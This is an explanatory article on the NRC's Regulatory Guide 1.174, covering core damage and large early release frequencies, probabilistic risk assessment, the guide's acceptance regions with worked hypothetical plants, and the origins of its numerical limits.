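# Regulatory Guide 1.174: judging nuclear plant changes by total risk and added risk

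## What do the NRC's two risk measures count, and what are they compared with?

Regulatory Guide 1.174 is guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors. It describes how a company that runs a nuclear power plant can use estimates of accident risk when it asks the NRC for permission to change the plant or the way it operates. The NRC first issued the guide in 1998, and the third revision is *An Approach for Using Probabilistic Risk Assessment in Risk-Informed Decisions* (2018). In the guide's central test, NRC staff look at how much risk the plant already carries and how much the change would add. They express both as the yearly frequency of two kinds of accident: those that severely damage the reactor core, and those that release a large amount of radioactivity before people nearby have time to shelter or leave.

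### Licences and amendments

The company that holds a plant's operating licence is the licensee. The plant's licensing basis sets out the licensee's duties and the terms under which the plant may run. It consists of the NRC's regulations, the conditions in the licence, the safety analysis report that describes the plant, the licensee's commitments to the NRC, and the technical specifications. Technical specifications are operating limits, such as how many hours a pump may stay out of service for repair or how often the crew must test a valve.

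A licensee can make some changes without the NRC's approval. If a change alters the terms of the licence, federal regulations require the licensee to apply for an amendment and fully describe the change. A licensee may also ask for an exemption from a particular rule. The guide covers only changes that need the NRC's approval. Many are routine, such as allowing more time to finish a repair or inspecting a set of pipes less often. They save money and labour, but some make an accident slightly more likely.

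### Core damage and large early release

Both risk measures are rates per reactor-year. A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year, so 100 reactors running for one year add up to 100 reactor-years, as does one reactor running for 100 years.

Core damage frequency (CDF) is the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year in which the reactor core suffers severe damage. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a question-and-answer report by NRC staff, defines core damage as a condition in which the cooling water falls below the top of the fuel and the fuel heats up until prolonged oxidation and severe damage are likely. This must involve enough of the core that its radioactivity could harm people off the site if it escaped. Core damage is less severe than a meltdown. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, about 40 minutes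 passed between the first uncovering of fuel and the first melting. Core damage also doesn't necessarily lead to a release, because the containment building around the reactor may hold.

Large early release frequency (LERF) is the estimated number of accidents per reactor-year that release a large amount of radioactivity before people nearby can take protective action. Whether a release counts as early therefore depends on how quickly people can evacuate as well as on the reactor. A release counts as large if it could cause early health effects, meaning acute radiation injury or death. The American definition sets no numerical threshold.

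The three best-known reactor accidents all damaged a core, but they differ on this second measure. Siu and colleagues give the amount of radioactive iodine each released in terabecquerels, a unit of radioactivity. Three Mile Island began releasing radioactivity after about 3 hours, two days before any evacuation started, but it released only 0.55 terabecquerels. Fukushima Dai-ichi released about 130,000 in 2011, but the release began about 15 hours into the accident, about 9 hours after the evacuation started. Chernobyl released about 1.2 million in 1986, almost immediately and ten hours before the evacuation started. Siu and colleagues count only Chernobyl as a large early release, and they concede that even this takes some judgment, since nobody off the site suffered acute effects.

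### From a power failure to a frequency

Accidents are too rare for engineers to estimate a single plant's core damage frequency (CDF) from the historical record, so they use a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). This model lists accident sequences and estimates their frequencies and, in its fuller forms, their consequences. A Level 1 PRA stops at core damage, a Level 2 PRA continues to the release of radioactivity from the plant, and a Level 3 PRA also estimates the effects on people outside the plant.

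Each sequence starts with an initiating event, such as a storm that cuts the plant off from the electricity grid. The reactor shuts down, but its fuel keeps giving off heat, and most of the pumps that carry the heat away need power. Emergency diesel generators should start. If they all fail, the plant is in a station blackout, and the crew has a limited time to restore power or find another way to cool the fuel. If the crew does neither in time, the core is damaged. If the containment then fails quickly, radioactivity escapes before people nearby have evacuated.

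The analyst assigns a frequency to the initiating event and a probability to each later failure, given that everything before it in the sequence has already happened. Multiplying the initiating frequency by the probabilities up to any point gives the frequency of reaching that point. The numbers below are illustrative and do not describe a real plant.

| Step | Illustrative value | Frequency of getting this far, per reactor-year |
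|---|---|---|
| The plant loses power from the grid | 5×10⁻² per reactor-year (once in 20 years on average) | 5×10⁻² |
| Every emergency generator fails | 2×10⁻³ | 1×10⁻⁴ |
| The crew does not restore cooling in time | 0.1 | 1×10⁻⁵ (core damage) |
| The containment fails before people have left | 0.02 | 2×10⁻⁷ (large early release) |

Suppose the plant has two generators and each fails to start one time in 50. If the failures were independent, both would fail together one time in 2,500, a probability of 4×10⁻⁴. The figure in the table's second row is five times higher because a single cause, such as a bad batch of fuel, can disable both generators. Common-cause failures like this were among the important findings of the first comprehensive PRA of nuclear plants, the NRC's Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

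A real PRA contains thousands of sequences, which start from pipe breaks, fires, floods, earthquakes and other events. The plant's CDF is the sum of the frequencies of all sequences that end in core damage, and its LERF is the same sum for those that end in a large early release. These totals are the plant's base risk.

Suppose the licensee now asks to keep a generator out of service for longer repairs, and this raises the probability that all the generators fail from 2×10⁻³ to 2.4×10⁻³. The core damage frequency of the sequence rises from 1×10⁻⁵ to 1.2×10⁻⁵. If nothing else in the model changes, the change in the plant's CDF, written ΔCDF, is 2×10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. The same steps give a ΔLERF of 4×10⁻⁸. Siu and colleagues point out that many of the model's uncertainties affect these differences less than the totals, because the same model, with the same flaws, produces the figures for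 both before and after the change.

### What 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year means

The guide's limit for a plant's total CDF is 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. For one reactor, that is about a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage in any given year, or about 0.4 percent over forty years of running. The equivalent figure of 10,000 years is an average waiting time, far longer than any reactor will operate, and does not mean that a reactor will run safely for that long and then fail.

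If 100 reactors each had a core damage frequency (CDF) of exactly 10⁻⁴ a year, the frequency of core damage somewhere among them would be 10⁻² a year. That is one accident per century on average, and a chance of just under 10 percent in any decade. Siu and colleagues derive about the same frequency for a 100-reactor American fleet from studies that plant owners completed in the mid-1990s. They estimate about half that, 5×10⁻³ a year, for the 2016 fleet. Some of the fall came from changes to the plants and some from changes in the models.

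After Fukushima, critics objected that PRAs gave much lower accident rates than a simple count of accidents, and Siu and colleagues wrote the NRC report in reply. The United States has had one core damage accident, Three Mile Island, in about 3,840 reactor-years. From this, they estimate a rate of about 3×10⁻⁴ per reactor-year, with a 90 percent range from 1×10⁻⁵ to 8×10⁻⁴. The PRA estimates they collected for 61 reactors run from about 4×10⁻⁶ to 1×10⁻⁴, with a median near 5×10⁻⁵. They reject the simple count as a basis for regulation because it treats all plants as identical and ignores everything owners have changed since 1979. The objection seems fair, although it comes from staff of the agency that relies on the models. But the median PRA estimate also lies within the range from the simple count, so one accident in 3,840 reactor-years is too little evidence to confirm or refute the models.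 Siu and colleagues do grant that analysts should recheck their assumptions when the two methods give very different results.

### Total risk and added risk

A regulator who has these estimates can set an absolute criterion, which limits total risk whatever its cause, and an incremental criterion, which limits the risk that one decision adds.

An absolute limit and an incremental limit can lead to different decisions on the same request. Suppose a plant has a base CDF of 2×10⁻⁵ and its owner wants a change that would add 3×10⁻⁵. Under an absolute limit of 10⁻⁴, the owner may go ahead, since the new total of 5×10⁻⁵ is half the limit. Under an incremental limit of 10⁻⁵, the regulator turns the request down, since the increase is three times the limit. There is a case for either decision. The plant would still be well inside the range that the regulator tolerates elsewhere, but a single amendment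 would have made core damage two and a half times as frequent as before.

In the guide, the NRC applies limits on added risk and total risk together. The size of the increase in risk puts a request into one of three bands, and in the middle band the decision depends on the plant's base risk.

### The safety goals and adequate protection

CDF and LERF count accidents, but by themselves they don't show how much risk is acceptable. The NRC uses the safety goals in its 1986 policy statement to judge that. The goals are that nuclear plants should add no significant risk to people's life and health, and that the risk to society should be no greater than that of generating electricity by competing means. Two quantitative health objectives (QHOs) put numbers on these goals. For people near a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt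 death from all other accidents they face. The risk of fatal cancer from the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

Checking a plant directly against these objectives would require a Level 3 PRA, which adds assumptions about what happens outside the plant. So the NRC uses the two accident frequencies as stand-ins, CDF for the risk of cancer death and LERF for the risk of prompt death.

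The safety goals grew out of the recommendations of the presidential commission on Three Mile Island. Travers (2001), then the NRC's executive director, reminded the commissioners in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* that the goals had never been a regulation, though they had influenced regulatory decisions. According to an NRC staff paper (1998), the commissioners told the staff in 1990 to use the goals to define "how safe is safe enough".

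The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 sets a separate legal minimum, under which the NRC must have reasonable assurance of "adequate protection" of the public, whatever the cost. The agency judges whether a plant meets this minimum from its design, construction, operation, maintenance, quality assurance and compliance with the rules. No accident frequency defines the minimum, so a calculated CDF above 10⁻⁴ does not by itself mean that a plant is illegally unsafe.

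The NRC accepts only small increases in risk. It writes that it could in theory have let licensees drop every measure not required for adequate protection, the legal minimum, if the measure did little for safety or cost more than it was worth. It chose the stricter policy because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep turning up even in a mature industry. It wants reactors to run routinely at "a prudent margin above adequate protection", and it gives the accident-frequency objectives derived from the safety goals as an example of such a margin.

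### The 1995 policy and the guide's legal status

The NRC wrote most of its rules without PRA. In its traditional approach, called deterministic, engineers choose a set of accidents that a plant must withstand and require safety systems that can cope with them even if one component fails. This approach considers probability implicitly, through the choice of accidents and requirements such as duplicate equipment for emergency cooling. For instance, the set excludes rupture of the reactor vessel because the agency thought it too improbable. But the chosen accidents may not be the ones that matter most. The 1975 study found that a small pipe break could contribute more to risk than the large break designers had to plan for.

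Both major investigations of Three Mile Island recommended wider use of PRA. *Use of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Methods in Nuclear Regulatory Activities* (1995), an NRC policy statement, formally committed the agency to using PRA more in all regulatory matters, as far as methods and data allowed, to complement the deterministic rules. PRA would also support defense in depth, the use of several successive protections so that the failure of one does not by itself harm the public. The agency meant to use the results to remove needlessly strict requirements and to justify new ones where the evidence supported them. One commenter on the draft saw a bias towards deregulation, while another feared an extra layer of rules. The NRC replied that it did not intend PRA to replace defense in depth and wanted to focus on matters that were truly significant to safety. Another commenter wanted each licensee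 to decide whether to use PRA, and the NRC answered that the policy encouraged PRA but did not require it.

In the same document, the NRC also said that it would not use the safety goals for decisions about individual licences, including requests for relief from unnecessary requirements. Three years later it came close to doing so with Regulatory Guide 1.174, which is for judging requests from individual plants. The NRC's *Use of PRA in Plant-Specific Reactor Regulatory Activities* (1998), the notice that announced the guide, traces the guide's numerical limits partly to the health objectives.

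Following the guide is voluntary. A notice at the front of the NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* explains that binding requirements appear only in laws, NRC regulations, licences and orders. A licensee that needs an amendment must apply for one, but it may support the application with a different method if that gives the NRC enough information to make the findings the law requires. It may also submit no risk estimate, in which case the staff examine the risk only if they see special circumstances. A licensee that relies on a risk estimate must show that its methods and data suit the decision.

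## Which plant changes does Regulatory Guide 1.174 accept?

The NRC revised the guide in November 2002, May 2011 and January 2018. The January 2018 version, Revision 3, is still the latest in the NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, a list of guides last updated on 18 February 2026. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an expert panel that advises the agency, was still citing Revision 3 in July 2026, in its *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026). When the NRC announced Revision 3, it described the main change as fuller guidance on defense in depth. The revision also updated the two charts that contain the guide's numerical test.

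### The two charts

One chart is for core damage frequency (CDF) and the other is for large early release frequency (LERF). The horizontal axis of each chart shows the plant's base risk, and the vertical axis shows the increase the proposed change would cause. A request is plotted as a point on each chart, and the NRC treats it according to the regions where its points fall. All figures below are per reactor-year.

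| Region | Increase in CDF | Increase in LERF | Condition on the plant's total risk | What the NRC does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| III | Below 10⁻⁶ | Below 10⁻⁷ | None | Considers the request, even if nobody has calculated the total |
| II | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | CDF below 10⁻⁴ on the first chart, LERF below 10⁻⁵ on the second | Considers the request only if the licensee can reasonably show that the total meets the condition |
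| I | Above 10⁻⁵ | Above 10⁻⁶ | A low total does not help | Does not normally consider the request |

For CDF, then, the NRC considers an increase if either of these holds:

- ΔCDF < 10⁻⁶
- 10⁻⁶ ≤ ΔCDF ≤ 10⁻⁵ and total CDF < 10⁻⁴

The test for LERF is the same with every number divided by ten.

A request has to satisfy both charts. The NRC needs the second chart because some changes barely affect the chance of core damage but make the containment more likely to fail to hold the radioactivity. During some shutdown work, the containment is open and a separate limit on LERF is impractical, so the NRC lets licensees use a stricter guideline for base CDF instead, and gives 10⁻⁵ as an example. This is the same as the ordinary limit on total LERF, which makes sense if any core damage accident with the containment open could become a large release.

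The limits on the change are fixed amounts, not percentages of the plant's existing risk. An increase in CDF of 9×10⁻⁶ is in Region II for every plant. At a plant with a base CDF of 9×10⁻⁵, it would raise the CDF by a tenth. The lowest estimates that Siu and colleagues collected for American reactors were about 4×10⁻⁶, and the same increase would more than triple a CDF that low. Both plants would end up with a total CDF below 10⁻⁴.

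The NRC says that requests meeting these conditions will be "considered". It can still refuse them on other grounds, because the charts only show whether the added risk is small enough.

### Decreases and combined requests

A change that clearly lowers CDF satisfies the CDF guideline, however high the plant's total CDF is, and the same is true of LERF. The charts have no region for decreases because their axes are logarithmic and never reach zero. The licensee doesn't have to calculate the plant's base risk for such a change. It usually doesn't need a detailed calculation of the decrease either, if it understands what drives the risk well enough to explain why the net effect is a reduction.

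Licensees can also use decreases to offset increases. A licensee may put several changes into one request, and the NRC then compares their combined effect with the charts. A package could in principle hide a bad change behind a good one, so the NRC sets conditions on any package in which a part increases risk:

- The licensee must quantify each change separately as well as the net result.
- The changes should normally be related, for instance because they affect the same system or the same group of accident sequences.
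- The package should not increase the risk from accident sequences that are already significant, or create significant new ones.
- The licensee should not trade more risk from fairly likely events, such as the rupture of a tube in a steam generator, for less risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes.

The last condition rules out some trades that look neutral on the charts. A plant's calculated CDF would stay the same if a change added 3×10⁻⁶ from tube ruptures and removed 3×10⁻⁶ from earthquakes. One good reason to refuse this trade is that estimates for rare events tend to be less certain, so the plant might be accepting a well-supported increase in risk in return for a doubtful reduction.

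### Small increases at plants with high base risk

In Region III, the licensee need not calculate the plant's total risk. If there are signs that total CDF may be considerably higher than 10⁻⁴, or total LERF considerably higher than 10⁻⁵, the NRC wants the focus to be on lowering the risk, and the licensee may have to show why it should not take steps to do so. The NRC gives three examples of such signs:

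- An analysis that covers only some hazards already gives a figure significantly above the limit.
- An analysis of the plant's safety margins has found a potential vulnerability.
- The plant's operating history suggests a safety problem.

A licensee whose plant shows signs of high risk may still get its change, but the burden is on the licensee to show that reducing the base risk is unnecessary or impractical. The NRC puts no number on "considerably".

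Because the licensee does not have to calculate the total, the absolute criterion can miss a plant that is well above 10⁻⁴. No one would know, and the NRC would treat the plant's request for a small risk increase like any other. The three signs reduce that danger, but only if someone has already studied the plant or it has already had trouble.

### Why the boundaries are blurred

The NRC deliberately blurs the lines between the regions on its charts and describes the numbers as indicative. It says that it wants to keep its discretion over licensing decisions, and that PRA results are too approximate to place a request in a region on the numbers alone. An increase of 0.98×10⁻⁶ is in Region III and one of 1.02×10⁻⁶ is in Region II, but PRA is not precise enough to distinguish them reliably. Darker shading on the charts means closer technical review and more attention from NRC management.

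The blurred boundaries between regions can help a licensee. If the calculated increase is in Region I, the licensee may argue that the NRC should treat the request as if it were in Region II, and likewise from Region II to Region III. It might show that the change has benefits the PRA does not include, or that the PRA overstates some of the risk by design. The NRC warns that the licensee must then also look for harms the PRA leaves out, such as extra work for the operators. If the argument depends on new protective measures, the licensee has to include them in the PRA.

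The blurring can also make a request harder, because the NRC expects more detail as the results approach a limit. A licensee whose figures are near or slightly over a limit should also address questions that the charts leave out. It should explain which accidents contribute most to the result, how realistically the model treats them, and how earlier changes have affected the plant's risk. It should weigh the benefit of the change against the added risk and say whether it could make the change with less added risk. If base risk seems to be above the guideline, the licensee should also discuss how practical it would be to lower that risk.

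This flexibility does not apply when licensees approve changes themselves, which some programmes allow without a separate NRC decision each time. Under these programmes, a licensee that exceeds the limits must not treat the guidelines as met, though it may send the change to the NRC with more information.

The NRC is now proposing hard limits for a much wider class of changes. A federal regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, already lets licensees make some changes without approval, provided the changes raise the likelihood of accidents and equipment malfunctions no more than minimally. The NRC's proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let licensees use risk estimates to show this. According to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, ΔCDF would have to be below 5×10⁻⁷ and ΔLERF below 5×10⁻⁸, half the upper limit of Region III in each case. Cumulative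 risk would also have to stay below 10⁻⁴ for CDF and 10⁻⁵ for LERF.

A licensee acting alone would thus have to meet criteria for both added and total risk for even the smallest increase, whereas Regulatory Guide 1.174 sets no condition on total risk for small increases. The stricter test is reasonable because no NRC reviewer would be there to notice signs of high base risk. The NRC's *Executive Order 14300* (2026), slides for an August public meeting, lists 16 July 2026 as the proposal date and December 2026 as the estimated date of the final rule.

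### Seven hypothetical plants

Comparing the guide with rules that use only one of its two criteria shows the effect of combining them. A purely absolute rule might accept any change that leaves total CDF below 10⁻⁴ and total LERF below 10⁻⁵. A purely incremental rule might accept any change that adds no more than 10⁻⁵ to CDF and no more than 10⁻⁶ to LERF. Both rules use the guide's numbers, but each omits the other's criterion. The plants in the table are invented.

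| Plant | Base CDF | ΔCDF | Base LERF | ΔLERF | Under the guide | Absolute rule only | Incremental rule only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3×10⁻⁵ | 4×10⁻⁶ | 2×10⁻⁶ | 2×10⁻⁷ | Considered | Accept | Accept |
| B | 2×10⁻⁴ | 5×10⁻⁷ | 8×10⁻⁶ | 2×10⁻⁸ | Considered, with attention to lowering base CDF | Refuse | Accept |
| C | 2×10⁻⁵ | 2×10⁻⁷ | 1×10⁻⁶ | 2×10⁻⁶ | Not normally considered | Accept | Refuse |
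| D | 9.5×10⁻⁵ | 8×10⁻⁶ | 4×10⁻⁶ | 3×10⁻⁷ | Depends on the meaning of "total" | Refuse | Accept |
| E | 5×10⁻⁶ | 2×10⁻⁵ | 3×10⁻⁷ | 8×10⁻⁷ | Not normally considered | Accept | Refuse |
| F | 2×10⁻⁴ | 4×10⁻⁶ | 8×10⁻⁶ | 2×10⁻⁷ | Not considered | Refuse | Accept |
| G | 2×10⁻⁴ | −3×10⁻⁵ | 8×10⁻⁶ | −1×10⁻⁶ | Meets both guidelines | Refuse | Accept |

**Plant A** is the ordinary case, with both increases in Region II, so the licensee has to show that the totals are low enough. After the change, total CDF would be 3.4×10⁻⁵ and total LERF would be 2.2×10⁻⁶, both well below the limits.

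**Plant B** has twice the guideline CDF, but the proposed change would raise the plant's CDF by only a quarter of one percent. Both increases are in Region III. The NRC would consider the request and would probably ask what the licensee could do about the base risk. The absolute rule would prohibit even this change. The change would also fail the proposed test for changes without NRC approval, because the plant's total is too high and the increase is not below the limit of 5×10⁻⁷ but equal to it.

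**Plant C** passes on CDF and fails on LERF. Suppose its operator asks to do less frequent tests of the valves that seal the pipes running through the containment wall. The change would barely raise the chance of core damage, so the request is in Region III on the first chart. But a larger share of core damage accidents would release radioactivity early, which puts ΔLERF in Region I. The absolute rule would allow the change, because total LERF would triple but still be only 3×10⁻⁶.

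**Plant D** is in Region II on both charts, and its LERF meets the guideline. Its CDF is 9.5×10⁻⁵ before the change and would be 1.03×10⁻⁴ after it. The plant meets the CDF guideline if "total" means the risk before the change, but not if it means the risk afterwards. In that case, the licensee would have to cut the increase to less than 5×10⁻⁶.

The NRC labels the axis with base risk but writes the condition in terms of total CDF, and it does not say whether total CDF is measured before or after the change. The label favours measuring it before, because the base PRA represents the plant as built and operated. On that reading, one approved request could take a plant past the limit, but only to about 1.1×10⁻⁴, and the plant could then get no further increase in Region II. Measuring after the change better fits the idea of a limit on total risk. The difference is small for a single request,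 since plant D is close to two limits and would get a thorough review either way. A rule with hard limits would have to define the term. The absolute rule in the table has to count risk after the change, because otherwise a plant just below the limit could add any amount.

**Plant E** has the lowest base CDF of the seven plants, but the NRC would not normally consider its request, solely because the increase is too large. The change would multiply plant E's CDF by five, to 2.5×10⁻⁵, which is still lower than plant A's CDF before any change.

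**Plant F** proposes the same increases as plant A but has the same base CDF as plant B. Its LERF is acceptable, but its CDF fails the condition for Region II. Under an incremental rule, the NRC would have to treat A and F alike, whatever the limit, because their increases are identical. Under an absolute rule, it would have to refuse both B and F, because both are over the limit. The guide allows the NRC to consider A and B and turn F away.

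The change proposed at **Plant G** would make the plant safer, but its CDF would still be 1.7×10⁻⁴, which is above the limit, so the regulator would have to reject the change under the absolute rule. Anyone who wrote such a rule would surely add an exception for changes that lower CDF, but the regulator would then have to consider the change in CDF as well as the total.

A stricter incremental rule, with limits of 10⁻⁶ for CDF and 10⁻⁷ for LERF, would reject A and F and accept B. It would prevent more added risk, but a plant would gain nothing from having a low base risk. In Region II, a plant that has kept its total risk below the guideline can get approval for changes that a riskier plant cannot.

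### The five principles

The NRC expects every risk-informed change to meet five principles:

1. The change complies with current regulations, unless the licensee is explicitly asking for an exemption.
2. The change is consistent with defense in depth.
3. The change maintains sufficient safety margins.
4. Any increase in risk is small and consistent with the intent of the NRC's safety goals.
5. The licensee monitors the effect of the change by measuring performance.

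The charts apply only to the fourth principle. A licensee uses its PRA results to show that an increase in risk is small. The results may also help it argue that the change meets the other principles, but they cannot replace that argument. The NRC writes that none of the analyses is sufficient by itself.

Suppose a licensee wants the crew to start a pump by hand instead of having it start automatically when cooling water runs low. If the PRA uses a low probability of crew error, ΔCDF might be only 3×10⁻⁷, well inside Region III. The NRC could still reject the request on defense-in-depth grounds, because it prefers engineered systems and may consider it excessive to replace one with a procedure.

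The distinction also matters for the proposed rule on changes without NRC approval, which would also require licensees to maintain defense in depth and safety margins. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards supports the approach but notes that the draft guidance covers the PRA and the frequency limits in detail and offers little on how to judge those two requirements. For amendment requests under Regulatory Guide 1.174, NRC staff check the licensee's judgment. The committee recommends that the staff focus on these assessments in their early audits of changes that licensees approve themselves.

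### Why the NRC asks for more than adequate protection

The fourth principle is stricter than adequate protection requires. The NRC justifies this on the grounds that risk estimates are uncertain and safety problems are still being discovered. If a plant ran exactly at the legal minimum, a newly discovered problem could put it below. With a margin, the plant can still provide adequate protection while the licensee fixes the problem.

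A small calculated increase in risk is not enough to justify a change. The PRA itself is uncertain, so the NRC allows small increases only where it has reasonable assurance that enough defense in depth and safety margin will remain. It also expects the licensee to describe the benefits of any change that increases risk, and those benefits should be in proportion to the increase.

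## Where do the limits on total risk come from?

The limit of 10⁻⁵ on total LERF follows fairly closely from the health objectives in the NRC's 1986 safety goals. The limit of 10⁻⁴ on total CDF is several times stricter than those objectives require. The NRC chose this stricter limit to prevent core damage even in accidents that would hurt no one outside the plant.

### From death rates to accident frequencies

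The health objectives allow a plant to add up to 0.1 percent to the risks of death that people nearby already face. *Analysis of different quantitative safety goals for nuclear power plants* (Kim and Kim, 2018) uses an American accident death rate of about 5×10⁻⁴ a year, or one person in 2,000, and a cancer death rate of 1.9×10⁻³ a year, or about one in 530. The plant may add a thousandth of each, which is 5×10⁻⁷ a year for early death and 1.9×10⁻⁶ a year for death from cancer.

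Both allowances apply to an average person near the plant, which means within 1 mile for early death and within 10 miles for cancer. The NRC's 1983 draft used 50 miles for cancer. Travers (2000), in *Modifications to the Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, explains that a larger circle takes in many people at little risk, which lowers the average and makes the plant look safer. The NRC presents the cancer objective as its measure of risk to society, but the result is an average, so it doesn't rise with the number of people who live nearby.

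The other ingredient is the chance that an accident kills such a person. Kim and Kim take two values from an NRC study of 2007. They put the chance of early death at 0.03 for someone within a mile, given a large early release, and the chance of fatal cancer at 0.004 for someone within 10 miles, given core damage. These are the highest values in NUREG-1150, the NRC's 1990 assessment of severe accidents at five American plants. An accident's frequency multiplied by this chance gives the yearly risk to the individual, so the allowance divided by the chance gives the highest frequency that meets the objective:

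- Highest LERF = 5×10⁻⁷ ÷ 0.03 ≈ 1.7×10⁻⁵
- Highest CDF = 1.9×10⁻⁶ ÷ 0.004 ≈ 4.8×10⁻⁴

| | Early death and LERF | Cancer death and CDF |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly allowance per person | 5×10⁻⁷ | 1.9×10⁻⁶ |
| Highest frequency that meets it, per reactor-year | 1.7×10⁻⁵ | 4.8×10⁻⁴ |
| The NRC's limit, per reactor-year | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁴ |
| Yearly risk per person at a plant exactly on the limit | 3×10⁻⁷ | 4×10⁻⁷ |
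| Share of the allowance used | 60 percent | 21 percent |

The LERF limit is therefore the calculated figure rounded down. *Modifications to the Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Callan, 1998), a paper from the NRC's executive director at the time, confirms that the staff derived 10⁻⁵ from the early-death objective and the results of NUREG-1150. The margin is small: if the chance of early death at some site were above 0.05 instead of 0.03, a plant at the limit would exceed the objective, and NUREG-1150 covers only five plants. In 1997 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards wanted the NRC to calculate a LERF for each site to check that the proposed limit was suitable. One member, Thomas Kress, asked for a figure strict enough to cover every existing site. The NRC kept 10⁻⁵ for all sites.

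The CDF limit has much more slack, nearly a factor of five even with the highest cancer value, and the true slack is probably larger. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White, 2024), a paper for the advocacy group Nuclear Innovation Alliance, traces the assumptions to an accident in which the radioactivity bypasses the containment building. Multiplying the whole CDF by a value from such an accident treats every case of core damage as a large, unmitigated release, although in many cases the containment would hold. The advisory committee wrote in 1996 that the health objectives alone could allow a CDF above 10⁻³. That would be true if core damage gave the average person within 10 miles less than about a 0.002 chance of fatal cancer.

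These results depend on the choice of 0.1 percent, which was a judgment. Kim and Kim report that many industry commenters wanted 1 percent and thought 0.1 percent was too hard to achieve. At 1 percent, the same arithmetic would give a LERF limit of 1.7×10⁻⁴. That is higher than the CDF limit, so a plant could have met both limits without a working containment.

The allowances also rise and fall with the death rates they are based on. South Korea uses the same 0.1 percent rule, and Kim and Kim expect its plants to gain margin on the cancer objective because cancer deaths there are rising. This margin would grow even if the reactors became no safer.

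### Why the NRC chose 10⁻⁴ for core damage

The figure is older than the safety goals. NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history by Hossein Nourbakhsh, describes trial goals that the advisory committee proposed in October 1980, the year after the Three Mile Island accident. One was 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for large-scale melting of the fuel. The committee doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that melting was much rarer than that, given sabotage, earthquakes and other causes of multiple failures. It therefore proposed a separate limit on large releases once the fuel had melted, so that safety would not depend only on preventing melting.

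In NRC's *478th Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS)* (2000), the transcript of a December 2000 meeting, committee member Mario Bonaca recalls that the Atomic Industrial Forum, an industry body, used similar goals of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ before the NRC adopted its own. By his account, companies with reactors in densely populated areas promised to modify their plants if they missed these goals, because they wanted a fixed point beyond which the NRC would ask for nothing more. He called the result "almost a negotiated line". This is one participant's memory of events more than 14 years earlier, but it suggests that the number came from negotiation as well as calculation.

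In its 1986 policy statement, the NRC aimed for reasonable assurance that a severe core damage accident would not happen at an American plant, but it set no number for core damage. The staff proposed 10⁻⁴ in 1989, in SECY-89-102, and the commissioners approved it in June 1990. They called it "a very useful subsidiary benchmark" for the rules that are meant to prevent accidents, with "subsidiary" meaning that it ranked below the health objectives. They also wanted benchmarks of this kind to set minimum standards for both preventing accidents and limiting their effects. Joseph Murphy of the NRC staff told the December 2000 meeting that the memorandum recording this decision had been practically impossible to retrieve because only a few paper copies existed.

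The best argument for the stricter limit, a CDF of 10⁻⁴, is the size of the fleet. If 100 reactors each had a CDF of 10⁻³, which the advisory committee thought the health objectives might permit, there would be one severe core damage accident every ten years on average. At 10⁻⁴, there would be one per century. A regulator that allowed one every decade could hardly claim to be preventing severe accidents, even if most of them killed nobody off the site and every plant met the health objectives.

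In a 1997 memorandum attached to Callan's paper, NRC chairman Shirley Jackson agreed that the health objectives might lead to unacceptably large CDFs. But she noted that 10⁻⁴ is hard to justify on a societal basis, whereas the health objectives follow directly from a comparison with the other risks people face.

### The abandoned limit on large releases

The 1986 policy statement also proposed a third number for the staff to study: the frequency of large releases of radioactivity, early or late, should be below 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year. The statement didn't define "large", and the staff spent years looking for a definition. In 1993 they concluded that the guideline would be stricter than the health objectives however they defined a large release, and the commissioners agreed that June to end the work.

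The derivation of the LERF limit shows how far apart the two standards were. Releases at a frequency of 10⁻⁶ would use up the whole early-death allowance of 5×10⁻⁷ only if each one gave people within a mile a 50% chance of dying, but the highest chance in NUREG-1150 is 3%.

LERF replaced the 10⁻⁶ guideline, covering a narrower class of accidents and setting a limit ten times higher. The old guideline still influenced the new guide. In *Final Regulatory Guidance on Risk-Informed Regulation*, Callan (1997) proposed that NRC managers pay more attention to any change that raises LERF by more than 10⁻⁷, one percent of the limit, partly to respect the intent of the 10⁻⁶ guideline. White still lists a large release frequency below 10⁻⁶ among the figures the staff developed as stand-ins for the health objectives.

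Some other countries kept a limit on large releases to protect land as well as lives. Kim and Kim describe a common criterion of 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137, a long-lived form of caesium that can force people to move away for years. Canada limits the frequency of such a release to 10⁻⁶ a year, Finland to 5×10⁻⁷ and Sweden to 10⁻⁷. When Kim and Kim simulated a release of that size from a 1,400-megawatt plant, they found negligible deaths and only limited contamination.

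The American limits do not cover land contamination. A slow release that ruins farmland after everyone has left does not count towards the large early release frequency (LERF), however large it is. In 2000 the NRC staff recommended against a numerical goal for contaminated land, partly because the available models predicted contamination poorly. They suggested a general statement that there be no adverse impact on the environment. The commissioners rejected that wording and allowed only a reference to the need to minimise such effects. Murphy attributed their caution to the Environmental Protection Agency's legal trouble with similar language.

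### The objection that 10⁻⁴ is too strict

When the NRC published the draft of Regulatory Guide 1.174 for comment in 1997, the industry questioned the limit on total CDF for three reasons. It argued that the limit was much stricter than the health objectives. Many plants would exceed the limit once their owners counted every kind of accident, and those owners could then propose few changes. The limit would also discourage owners from making that full count, since adding fires, earthquakes or shutdown periods to a PRA can only raise the total.

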